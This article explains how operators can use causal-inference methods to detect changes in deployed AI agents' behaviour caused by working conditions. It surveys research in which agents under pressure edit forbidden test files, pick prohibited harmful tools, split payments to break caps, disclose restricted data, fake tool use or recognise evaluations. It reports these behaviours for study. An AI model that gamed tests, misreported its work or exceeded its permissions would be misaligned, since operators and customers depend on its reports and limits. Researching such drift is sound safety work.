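# Detecting how working conditions change the behavior of deployed AI agents

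## What is condition-driven drift, and why look for it in operating records?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, inside software that feeds it instructions and results. Companies run agents in fleets of hundreds or thousands, often copies of one model doing different work. Condition-driven drift is a change in the agents' behavior caused by the conditions they work under, such as a long backlog or a run of rejected answers, while the model's weights stay the same. An operator can look for it by running tests or by studying the records a fleet produces as it works. Drawing causal conclusions from these records takes methods that economists and statisticians developed to study people, schools and firms. Few published studies have yet applied these methods to fleets of agents.

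Suppose an online retailer runs 1,000 customer-service agents. All are copies of one model with the same harness, which is the software around the model: its system prompt (standing instructions), tools, memory, and settings such as how much it reasons before acting. Half of the agents work through a queue of refund requests and half through billing disputes. Agents on both queues must verify the customer's identity before touching the account, and an analyst wants to know whether they skip that check. Each session, meaning one continuous run of an agent from its first instruction to its end, leaves a list of steps, so the analyst can see whether the identity lookup came before the refund.

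Although the fleet is hypothetical, its rule that agents verify a customer's identity is a common one. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents, requires the agent to look the customer up by email, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already given a user ID. Identity verification is also the first of eight rules for a refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how models grade other agents' step records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts skipped security questions as a violation when it scores customer-service agents. In an incident reported in The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, attackers took over high-profile accounts by asking a support chatbot to change the email address, which it did without verifying who was asking.

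### How behavior changes while the weights stay fixed

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. At each step, the model uses its weights and its context, which is all the text it has at that step, to compute probabilities for what to write next. The probability of action a is p(a | c, θ), where c is the context and θ the weights. An operator can hold θ constant for months, but c differs at every step of every session.

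*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) lists the inputs that can shape an agent's next step: conversation history, retrieved documents, persistent memory, tool outputs, workflow state, system instructions, human input and messages from other agents. A refund agent on its fortieth request, with six rejections in its context, is therefore working from different input than a fresh copy, and the two may skip the identity check at different rates.

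A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much an agent's behavior can depend on its context. The software normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so later steps can use it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the bug deleted older reasoning on every turn. The model's weights had not changed, but users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

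A condition can therefore change an agent's choices only if something brings it into the context or alters the harness. For example, an agent can't directly detect that 400 requests are waiting, but the backlog can still affect it through a status line in the prompt, an instruction to hurry, or messages from customers that reflect an hour's wait. Notes that an agent saves for later sessions can also carry traces of one day's conditions into the next.

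### Other changes that look the same

Researchers use "drift" loosely. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses it for gradual degradation over many interactions, and its figures, such as a median onset after 73 interactions, come from a simulation. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for an agent acting beyond its permitted scope. Hafez and colleagues use it for a weakening link between successive messages, which they measure without making any claim about causes. Condition-driven drift is defined by its cause, the agent's working conditions. It need not be gradual or involve a violation.

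That makes condition-driven drift easy to mistake for something else. If the share of refund requests with a skipped check rises from 4% to 6% in a month, the operator may have switched to a new model. New models bring new behaviors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from OpenAI's records of ChatGPT traffic. The release of GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

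A change in behavior may also come from a change in the harness. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to the deletion bug, a lower default for reasoning effort, and a system-prompt line that capped the length of replies. Each affected different traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The deletion bug was especially easy to mistake for condition-driven drift. It affected only sessions with a long idle period, so an analyst who didn't know about the bug could have concluded that idleness makes agents forgetful.

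The mix of tasks can also shift, which can change the overall violation rate even if every agent behaves as before. Suppose agents skip the check on 2% of refunds to the original card and on 10% of refunds to a new card. If new-card requests grow from 10% of the queue to 30%, the overall rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%. This matters in practice because violations tend to cluster on particular tasks. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, each model attempted each task four times, and tasks with at least one violation had violations in roughly 83–86% of attempts.

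Separating these explanations in real traffic is hard. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior over several ChatGPT releases and found that the median variation within one release was larger than the median change from one release to the next, although the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. So rates can change substantially while the model stays the same. But OpenAI also updated system prompts during those periods, and usage shifts with seasons, world events and new tools, so the variation within a release cannot be attributed to working conditions.

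Some harnesses might automatically lower reasoning effort when a queue grows long. This is a borderline case because the backlog changes what agents do, but through a setting, and the remedy is to change that setting. An operator can distinguish this from agents responding to the backlog itself only if the records include the reasoning effort setting.

### Conditions as variables

To study a condition, an analyst has to express it as a number or a label. Workload can be the number of tasks waiting when an agent picks up its next one, or the number waiting per active agent. Queue type is a label, such as "refund" or "billing dispute." Interaction history covers everything an agent has been through or read before the current step, so it needs several measures. These include rejections so far in the session, tasks completed, tokens (words or pieces of words) in the context, and whether the agent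 began by reading notes from an earlier session.

The time of measurement matters as much as the choice of variable. The count of rejections so far must include only those made before the request under study. Suppose an agent skips the check and a supervisor program rejects the work for that reason. A count taken at the end of the session would include that rejection, making it look as if rejections lead to skipped checks even though the skipped check came first.

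### What it means for a condition to have an effect

The claim that a backlog causes skipped checks compares two versions of the same event. Statisticians write the two versions as potential outcomes. Take one request, and call the queue busy if more than 200 others are waiting when an agent picks it up. Y(1) is 1 if the agent would skip the check with the queue busy, and 0 if it would carry it out. Y(0) is the same for a quiet queue. The effect of the backlog on that request is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect over all requests is

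E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average.

Suppose we knew how an agent would handle each of 1,000 requests on a busy queue and on a quiet one. It would skip a check on 30 requests in either case, on 30 only when the queue is busy, on 10 only when it is quiet, and never on the other 930. The skip rate would be 6% if all the requests arrived on a busy queue and 4% if they all arrived on a quiet one, so the average effect is 2 percentage points. That is a net difference of 20 requests, but the state of the queue changes the outcome for 40.

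We can't observe how an agent would handle one of those requests on both a busy queue and a quiet one, because each request meets an agent only once. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program cannot also spend that year on the standard one. The right-hand side of the equation offers a way around the problem, because some requests can supply information about E[Y(1)] and others about E[Y(0)].

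With an agent, unlike a fourth grader, an operator can copy a session and run it again with the backlog changed. Operators should use this advantage, but it doesn't fully remove the difficulty. It rests on what Holland calls a homogeneity assumption, that the rerun matches the original in everything else that matters. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs from an identical context can differ. The rerun environment may also differ from the live one. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations recorded with an earlier model, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations. The rate in actual use was 35.2, and they attribute most of the gap to differences between the two environments.

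To use the notation, we also have to answer two questions that "the effect of the queue" leaves vague, which are what unit the condition acts on and whether one unit's condition affects another's outcome. Holland requires that every unit could have met either condition. A refund request could never have been a billing dispute, so for a request, queue type is a fixed attribute and has no effect in this sense. An agent could have spent its morning on either queue, so it makes sense to ask how a morning of disputes would change its handling of the next request. Writing just Y(1) and Y(0) also assumes that the outcome for one request does not depend on the conditions of the others. Agents that share notes could easily violate this assumption. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that without it, each of N units has 2^N potential outcomes, one for every possible pattern of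 treatment.

### What a quasi-experiment borrows from an experiment

In an experiment, a researcher would flip a coin for each request to decide whether it meets a busy queue or a quiet one. Both groups are then random samples of all requests, so the busy group's skip rate estimates E[Y(1)], the quiet group's estimates E[Y(0)], and the difference between them estimates the average effect. This works because the coin flip makes the condition independent of the potential outcomes by design, as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges in Statistics*.

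In an ordinary fleet, nobody assigns working conditions at random. Busy hours may bring harder requests, for example. A factor like this, which affects both the condition and the behavior, is a confounder.

A quasi-experiment compares conditions that researchers did not assign but that varied in a way that can still support a causal conclusion. *Quasi-Experimentation Advances* (Trochim, 1986) credits the term to Campbell and Stanley in 1963. A close relative is the natural experiment, which the Nobel Prize (2021) lesson slides define as an experiment-like situation that arises in real life. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of John Snow, who inferred how cholera spreads by mapping cases against the water pumps people used.

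A quasi-experiment addresses the same question as an experiment. It also measures behavior after exposure to a condition and uses a comparison group of agents or tasks that did not meet the condition to estimate what would have happened without it. Because the condition was not assigned at random, the analyst needs an argument about why it varied. Suppose a server crash takes half of the refund agents offline for an afternoon. The backlog triples, though the customers are much the same as on any other afternoon. An analyst could compare skipped checks that afternoon with those on similar afternoons, and argue that the crash had nothing to do with who was asking for refunds. The argument would fail if the crash also slowed the identity-lookup tool, since that could also change how often agents skip checks. Someone who knows the system would have to determine whether this happened, because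 the skip rates alone cannot show it.

### Why look at records as well as run tests

The idea of treating a working fleet of agents as a set of experiments comes from *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a February 2026 post by Andy Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen on the blog Free Systems. They described a laboratory study in which repetitive, repeatedly rejected work shifted the attitudes that agents expressed. A company with thousands of agents in different task environments, they wrote, is "inadvertently running thousands of different alignment experiments simultaneously", and sees none of the results. For example, an agent on a complaint queue works in a different environment from one that drafts marketing copy. These are not strictly experiments, because nobody assigns the environments at random, but most econometric methods for observational data were first developed to study this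 kind of variation.

Real conditions are also hard to stage. An agent's session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation, and Williams and colleagues note that rebuilding that outside state exactly can be infeasible. Simulation is improving, though. The same team had one model imitate the tools used in OpenAI's internal coding sessions, with aids such as a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. When a second model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without the aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. But a convincing refund queue would also need hours of backlog and customers who react to it.

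Agents may also recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Williams and colleagues found a wider gap with GPT-5.2 as the detector: it labeled at least 98.9% of sessions from standard tests as evaluations, against 5.38% of production conversations. Both results show what models can detect when asked, not what they do unprompted. However, OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Reruns of real conversations raise far less suspicion than standard tests do, so test recognition is an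 argument against artificial scenarios more than against testing itself.

A fleet also encounters new combinations of backlog, queue and history every hour, at no extra cost and in greater numbers than most test suites cover. Calculator hacking is so rare in production that a test of 1,000 conversations would have less than a one-in-three chance of containing even one case.

In the Claude Code episode, Anthropic's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, working from outside the company, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching before it edited to editing first. The files showed that the agent's behavior had changed, but finding out why required Anthropic's knowledge of what it had altered and when.

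Randomizing on live traffic, for instance by randomly assigning agents to queues, gives better evidence than any quasi-experiment. However, operators often cannot or should not do this. Few retailers would deliberately let a backlog build up to test whether their agents stop checking the identity of people asking for money.

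## What evidence is there that conditions change how agents behave?

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers put agents in invented workplaces and varied the conditions. Dull work that was repeatedly rejected shifted the attitudes agents expressed by a few percent. Pressure to break a rule changed agents' behavior by between zero and tens of percentage points, depending on the model, the rule and the kind of pressure.

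### Repetitive work and stated attitudes

In the experiment that Hall, Imas and Nguyen reported on Free Systems, each agent played "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarize a technical document according to a strict rubric. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They varied four conditions, in every combination:

- The work. In half the sessions, a manager accepted the summary quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager sent adequate work back for five or six rounds of revision without explaining what was wrong.
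- The pay. After the task, agents learned that all four workers had earned the same, or that pay had differed because of performance, a coin flip or a bias toward a human-operated system.
- The manager's tone, either respectful or curt.
- The stakes. Half the agents read that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Each agent then rated political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agents that had gone through the repeated revisions were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. Their ratings changed most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favorable to redistribution and labor unions, but the other two models did not.

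The shifts were about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The researchers also reported them as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The largest d was −0.6, for Sonnet, which by convention is a medium to large effect. A small shift produced a d of this size because copies of the model gave very similar answers. If Sonnet's average moved by 0.3 points, the standard deviation was only about 0.5 points.

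Pay and treatment made no large difference, which surprised the researchers. The work itself mattered, but the sessions with repeated revisions combined several conditions. They were longer, had more text in the context, repeated the same task and contained unexplained rejections. Any of these could have caused the shift, and they call for different remedies. An operator might restart long sessions, for example, but answer unexplained rejections with better feedback.

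In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote two or three paragraphs of notes for a future instance of themselves. New agents then received these notes and did the lighter version of the work. Those with notes from the repeated-revision sessions still showed the shift on average. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but most described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised the next agent to "look for mechanisms of recourse or dialogue". The researchers call this result preliminary. If it holds, an agent's behavior could depend on the conditions another agent worked under earlier, and an analyst who recorded only the current agent's conditions would miss the cause.

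The experiment measured stated attitudes, not whether the agents went on to work carelessly or break rules. Some of the agents' writing showed that they knew they were in a study, which may have affected their answers. The researchers accept that the agents were in a sense role-playing. Hall hypothesizes that unexplained rejection pushes a model into the persona of a person in an unpleasant workplace (ThePrint, *Overworked AI agents are turning 'Marxists'. Stanford experiment shows why*, 2026). This explanation would not make the effect harmless, because a persona could also shape what an agent does.

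Hall told reporters that a follow-up was running agents in "windowless Docker prisons", closed software containers that offer fewer clues about the test. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published the results, and no one seems to have published a direct replication of the original experiment. The group is also studying test awareness. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes an experiment in which researchers tell some models that people will log, publish and review their reasoning, and compare them with models that get no notice.

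### From attitudes to actions

A shift in survey answers matters to an operator only if the agent's work changes too. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compared what seven models said about shortcuts with what they did. Each model first answered 200 workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. The same models then worked as coding agents on 20 small tasks that they could not complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions required all tests to pass for a task to count as done, and prohibited changes to the test file. An agent cheated if it edited that file or wrote code that violated the specification to satisfy the faulty test.

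GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in its 200 dilemmas, yet it cheated in 103 of 120 coding sessions. Across 21 combinations of model and pressure level, stated willingness and actual cheating were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.08 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Seven models are a small sample, and the dilemmas were not the same tasks as the coding work. Still, it would be unwise to use agents' survey answers to predict how often they skip an identity check.

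Cues in the conversation can also change how models answer questionnaires. Ozer and Nti asked models to choose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, and used the choices to estimate impatience. In the standard formula, a reward A that arrives after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a higher k means more impatience. Adding a sentence about being under pressure multiplied k by 2.8 in a fresh conversation, and by 12.6 when the model had already answered the questions once. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

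They also tried a scenario that resembles the Free Systems experiment. It described repeated failure and criticism without using the word "pressure". The scenario raised k only 1.4-fold, and the effect disappeared when they removed questionnaires in which the model had given the same letter for every answer. The models in that test only read a brief description of failures, though, and did not go through rounds of rejected work.

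### Pressure to finish

In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) ran the impossible coding tasks on 44 model versions in 2,640 sessions. Agents cheated in 64.7% of sessions without added pressure, 67.2% when the instructions described three failed attempts and warned of consequences for a fourth, and 61.4% when the instructions threatened to replace agents that failed. The model version accounted for 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure together accounted for about 5%.

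These averages don't rule out real effects in particular models. Nine of the 44 versions either cheated in every session or never cheated, so pressure could not have made a visible difference to them. The 44% also reflects the wide range of models in the sample. If every agent in a fleet runs the same version, the version explains none of the variation, so any effect of conditions makes up a larger share of what remains.

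Ozer and Nti's earlier study suggested a stronger effect. Among three models that cheated, the cheating rate rose from 68% without pressure to 86% after repeated failure, but it was 67% under a shutdown threat. However, they separated the two kinds of pressure only after seeing the data. Their preregistered test combined them, and its result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The average difference across 44 versions was also much smaller, which is another reason to treat the increase after repeated failure with caution.

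The wording of the task had a far clearer effect. Ozer and Nti added one sentence telling agents that the specification takes priority, that they should leave the faulty test failing, and that they could report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 sessions with this sentence, although five cheated in 65% to 100% of sessions without it. An operator who finds more violations under pressure should therefore check whether the instructions contain a conflict that makes violations more likely under pressure.

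*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects from deadlines, scarce resources and other pressures. In its 5,874 simulated tasks, an agent can reach its goal with a safe tool or a harmful one that the instructions forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, with a message explaining that the agent did not cause it. Meanwhile, the agent receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of how readily a model picks the harmful tool under pressure. When the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warning about the tool's consequences stayed the same.

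This design shows that agents will use a harmful tool when every permitted route fails. It is less informative about the effect of urgency itself, because by the time an agent reads the most urgent message, it has usually also seen more errors and built up a longer context. And because a run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool, a running total of misuse cannot fall as messages are added.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of pressure by hiding it from part of the agent. It gives the example of a travel planner that must get someone to Tokyo by 9:00 without booking a flight. The fastest train would arrive five hours late, and after several alternatives fail, the agent begins to treat the no-flight rule as negotiable. Violations fell when the researchers shielded the decision-making component from both urgency and setbacks. They conclude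 that perceived pressure, not the difficulty of the task, causes the violations. However, the shield also hid the evidence that no permitted option would work, so the experiment does not show how much urgency increases violations beyond what that evidence alone would cause.

*EAIR* (2026) studied teams of agents that pay compensation to customers, the setting closest to a refund desk. A team could pay out at most $40 per quarter, and agents could approve up to $20 without asking. Under mild pressure to meet performance targets, teams broke the cap through several individually permitted payments in 21 of 30 sessions. Under strong pressure, they did so in 26 of 30. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. The strong version also changed the prompt, the dashboard and the manager's warnings at once, so any effect can't be traced to one of them. A monitor, meaning a model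 or rule that labels behavior in session records, would miss these violations if it checked each payment separately.

A rule that requires verification can be much more robust. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested agents that had to verify a user before making a requested change. In 1,260 conversations in which users persisted without valid verification, no model broke the rule. One small model, Ministral 3B, gave way in 36% of conversations in which the user claimed authority, but in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Two GPT-6 models never made the change without verification and still acted on at least 98% of verified requests. An operator therefore cannot assume that insistent customers will get every agent to skip its identity checks. It also helps to record how a customer applied pressure, since claiming authority may have quite different effects from repeating a request.

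### Hostile managers, peers and memories

Agents also read messages from supervisors and peer agents, and notes in long-term memory. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested all three with 210 tasks and six models. It kept each task the same but made the supervisor, the peers or the memory supportive, neutral or hostile. Switching any one from supportive to hostile raised the rates of unauthorized disclosure, destructive operations and deficient work by 21.4 to 47.5 percentage points.

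These effects were much larger for some models than others. A hostile supervisor raised the share of sessions with at least one such failure from 30.0% under neutral conditions to 74.8% for GPT-5.2, but only from 12.9% to 21.4% for Tencent's HY-3.

The evidence that emotional content affects agents' actions, separately from requests and examples, remains weak, so these results don't show that unkind treatment makes agents unsafe. The hostile supervisor also asked the agent to act before approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations, so an agent that complied may simply have followed an instruction. The hostile memories come closer to emotional content, since they could contain resentment and suspicion, but some also contained precedents for acting first and skipping approval. In the Free Systems experiment, where a curt manager asked for nothing improper, tone had no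 large effect on attitudes.

*Workerville* also shows that an operator cannot predict the combined effect of several conditions by adding their separate effects. The rate of unauthorized disclosure was 16.5% with no hostile influences, 60.1% with two, and 50.3% with all three. Adding a supportive supervisor and protective peers to a hostile memory raised the overall failure rate by 14.5 percentage points. Luo and colleagues suggest that additional hostile messages may become redundant or conflict with one another, but they did not test this explanation. An effect of backlog measured in agents with clean memories may therefore not apply to agents that have notes from a bad week in memory or have learned to cheat from their peers.

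### Long histories and automatic summaries

As a long session fills the context, rules from the start of the session make up a smaller part of what the model reads. When the context approaches its limit, many harnesses use compaction, in which a model writes a summary of the session that replaces the older text. If the summary leaves out the rule about checking identity, the agent continues without that rule.

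Hafez and colleagues cite recent work that found that constraints can be lost after compaction, and that information can remain in the context but stop being useful. They note that a system can lose information in this way while every component reports success. In a refund queue, for example, the summary could finish without an error and the agent could keep issuing refunds normally. The only sign of a change would be the missing identity lookups.

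Ozer and Nti's added sentence eliminated cheating in models that otherwise cheated most of the time. A summary that dropped such a sentence could plausibly have the opposite effect, although they did not test compaction. In *Workerville*, Luo and colleagues had a program deliberately insert supportive or hostile material into its summaries of the agent's memory, and the hostile version led to a failure rate 33.5 points higher. An ordinary summary would more likely omit something than add resentment, so this result shows that summaries can influence actions, but it is weak evidence of how often compaction causes harm.

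People often cite *Agent Drift* as evidence of gradual decline over a long history, because it reports that drift begins after a median of 73 interactions. That figure comes from a simulation of 847 workflows, which compared later interactions with the first 20 and counted drift as starting when an index of 12 measures fell below 0.85. Even the correct answers came from the simulation's settings. The figure therefore follows from assumptions about how agents behave, and operators should not use it to decide when to restart a session.

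### Server load and rounding errors

Server load can change an agent's output even when its context stays the same. Model providers process requests from many users together in batches, which tend to be larger when more requests arrive at once. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, discusses a September 2025 article in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main reason the same prompt can produce different answers, even with fixed settings.

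To choose the next token, a model adds up many long lists of numbers. The chip splits each list into blocks, adds up each block and combines the totals. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that the batch size affects how the chip splits the lists, and therefore the order of the additions.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum, because computers store numbers with limited precision and round the results. In exact arithmetic, the order would make no difference. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because rounding would remove each 0.4. Adding the small numbers first, 100 + (0.4 + 0.4), would give 101.

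The real errors are much smaller, but they still change the scores that the model computes for possible next tokens. Usually the same token still scores highest, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can reverse their order. The chosen token then becomes part of the context for the next step, so the two versions can diverge further. For example, one session might continue with an identity lookup and the other with a refund.

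LMSYS, which works on software for running language models, tested how batch size affects the output of a small model, Qwen3-8B. Across 50 trials, the same prompt in batches of different sizes produced three or four distinct outputs, depending on the software used for one part of the calculation. One test with longer prompts produced between 10 and 18. When LMSYS made the software add numbers in a fixed order, each prompt produced only one output, but the model ran about 34% slower on average. Most operators will probably accept the variation, especially since their agents already choose words partly at random.

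There is no obvious reason why rounding errors should make agents more careless. They depend on the numbers and the order of addition, not on whether a token leads to an identity check. Across many different requests, some errors should tip an agent toward the check and others away from it. But for a single prompt, a particular batch size could favor the same choice every time, so replaying one session would be a poor test of the average effect.

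The relevant load is also that on the provider's servers, which may have little to do with the length of the operator's own queue, though both can rise in the same busy hour. If agents consistently skip more checks at such times, rounding is an unlikely cause. More likely causes are timeouts, messages from impatient customers, or a harness that lowers or switches off reasoning to save time.

### From the laboratory to working fleets

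Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments. These can show that a condition can change behavior, but operators can't use their violation rates to predict what will happen in ordinary work. Researchers often choose tasks that make violations likely, because rare events would take far more sessions to study. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, for instance, includes a useful but unauthorized shortcut in every task. The more capable models took one in 43% to 61% of runs, and the paper warns against treating its results as an estimate for ordinary deployments. In a refund queue where most customers pass the identity check on the first try, an agent would have far fewer reasons to take a shortcut.

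Laboratory tests can also understate how much conditions matter in deployment. A laboratory session may last a few minutes, while a deployed agent can work for hours and use notes from weeks of earlier sessions. An effect too small to notice in 60 coding tasks could still matter to a retailer that handles thousands of refunds a day.

Evidence from deployed systems, such as Anthropic's account of the Claude Code bug and OpenAI's comparisons of ChatGPT releases, shows behavior changing in real use, but this work was not designed to estimate the effect of backlog, rejection or other working conditions. None of the studies above is a quasi-experiment on how working conditions affect a deployed fleet of agents.

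A detailed record of one agent's work may not show which condition changed its behavior. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows an agent that ran roughly 100 experiments over about ten weeks to design image-recognition models. The agent strongly preferred small changes. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this mainly to a workflow rule that kept a change only if it immediately improved the result, and partly to caution after bolder ideas had failed. The agent's progress stalled for dozens of experiments and recovered when it gained access to research literature. But the researchers had changed several other parts of the workflow at the same time, so they could not tell how much of the recovery came from the literature.

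## Why is it misleading to compare busy agents with quiet ones?

Busy agents usually differ from quiet ones in more than workload. They may receive harder tasks, or their own poor work may have created the backlog. If analysts simply compare violation rates, they attribute the effects of all these differences to workload. They can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but they need other evidence to judge how much unrecorded differences matter.

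### A gap without an effect

Take an invented example in which workload has no effect at all. The retailer puts all its customer requests in one queue. Agents skip the identity check on 10% of billing disputes and 2% of routine requests, however many others are waiting. Disputes make up 60% of the work in busy hours and 20% in quiet hours, so the skip rates are:

- Busy hours: (0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 2%) = 6.8%
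- Quiet hours: (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.6%

The gap is 3.2 percentage points. An analyst who saw only these two rates might conclude that a backlog almost doubles the risk of a skipped check. The retailer might then pay for more agents to shorten the queue, but the number of skipped checks would stay the same.

A causal diagram shows where the gap comes from. In such a diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Suppose customers come home in the evening, look at their bank statements and write to the retailer. Evenings then bring both a longer backlog and more disputes, and agents skip more checks on disputes:

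backlog ← hour of day → type of request → skipped check

The backlog doesn't cause agents to skip the check, but the two rise together because the hour affects both. Statisticians call this indirect connection a backdoor path. The analyst can block it by comparing requests of the same type, which shows that busy and quiet agents alike skip the check on 10% of disputes and 2% of routine requests. This works only if the hour affects skipped checks through request type alone. If evening customers were also more impatient, and their impatience made agents skip checks, a second path would remain open.

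### Dispatchers can create a gap or hide one

Some fleets have a dispatcher, software that assigns tasks to agents. If it sends disputes to the agents with the best records, those agents will skip more checks than the others because their work is harder. Disputes also take longer, so the same agents will have the longest queues.

A dispatcher can also bias the comparison the other way. If it sends disputes to the agents with the least to do, disputes might make up 60% of quiet agents' work and 20% of busy agents' work. The rates in the example would then reverse, and busy agents would appear more careful. If a heavy workload also added 3.2 points to the skip rate, both groups would skip 6.8% of checks, and the analyst would see no effect.

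Public data on coding agents has the same problem, because users decide which agent gets which job. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,156 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for a project's maintainers to accept or reject. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of changes to documentation but only 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than one that mostly builds features. Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than OpenAI Codex (61.6% against 77.9%) but a higher one on software tests (64.7% against 59.6%).

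The mix of tasks also changed over time. New features' share of Devin's work grew by 9.8 percentage points while its acceptance rate was rising. Pinna and colleagues suggest that the rise in acceptance may therefore understate Devin's improvement. They make no causal claim, since users' expertise and projects' review policies could also have affected the rates.

### When poor work lengthens the queue

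Backlogs and skipped checks can also occur together because the skipped checks create the backlogs. If an agent skips the identity check and a supervisor program sends the case back, that case rejoins the queue.

Even a modest number of returned cases can overload a fleet that is near capacity. Suppose 1,000 new requests arrive each day and the agents can handle 1,100. If 5% of handled cases come back, the agents have to handle about 1,000/(1 − 0.05) = 1,053 a day, and the queue stays short. If 20% come back, they have to handle 1,250, so the backlog grows every day.

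As with rejections, counting the backlog before the agent handles the request helps but doesn't solve the whole problem. A faulty prompt introduced in the morning could cause skipped checks all day. Cases returned because of the morning's skipped checks would lengthen the afternoon's queue, so the analyst would find more skipped checks when the queue was long. The faulty prompt would be a confounder, since it affects both the queue length and the number of skipped checks.

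### What not to adjust for

Adjusting for something that the condition itself changed can hide a real effect or create a false one, so adjusting for everything in the records isn't necessarily safe.

Suppose the harness lowers reasoning effort when the queue grows long, and agents that reason less skip more checks. An analyst who compares only sessions with the same reasoning effort will find little or no effect of queue length, because that comparison captures only the effects that don't go through reasoning effort. An operator who wants to know what happens when queues grow should not adjust for reasoning effort.

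An analyst can find a false effect by selecting sessions based on something that both the condition and the behavior affect. Suppose agents skip 4% of checks in both quiet and busy hours. The harness flags a session for human review if the customer waited too long or the refund looks suspicious. It flags half of the sessions with a skipped check. Of the other sessions, it flags 2% in quiet hours and 20% in busy hours, when waits are longer.

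Of 1,000 quiet-hour sessions, reviewers would see 20 with a skipped check and about 19 without. Of 1,000 busy-hour sessions, they would see 20 with a skipped check and 192 without. The skip rate among flagged sessions would be 51% in quiet hours and 9% in busy hours, so an analyst who studied only those sessions would conclude that a backlog makes agents far more careful.

A useful rule is to adjust for features that were fixed before the agent encountered the condition, such as the type of request, the amount of money involved and the customer's first message. Adjusting for later features needs a specific justification.

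### Stratifying, weighting and doubly robust estimation

The simplest adjustment is to stratify, which means comparing busy and quiet requests within each type and then averaging the differences. Let T be 1 for a request on a busy queue and 0 for one on a quiet queue, let Y be 1 if the agent skipped the check, and let X be the recorded features. The estimate is

Σₓ P(X = x) × (E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]),

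where the vertical bar means "among requests with". With 1,000 busy and 1,000 quiet requests in the example, disputes make up 800 of the 2,000, or 40%. The estimate is 0.4 × (10% − 10%) + 0.6 × (2% − 2%) = 0, which is correct.

Stratifying becomes impractical when there are many features. Ten features with three possible values each would make 59,049 groups, most of them empty. Analysts can instead combine the features into a propensity score, which is the probability that a request with those features meets the condition:

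e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x).

In the example, 600 of the 800 disputes arrived on a busy queue, so their score is 0.75. The score for routine requests is 400/1,200, or one third. The analyst then gives each busy request a weight of 1/e(x) and each quiet request a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)). The estimated effect is the average over all n requests of

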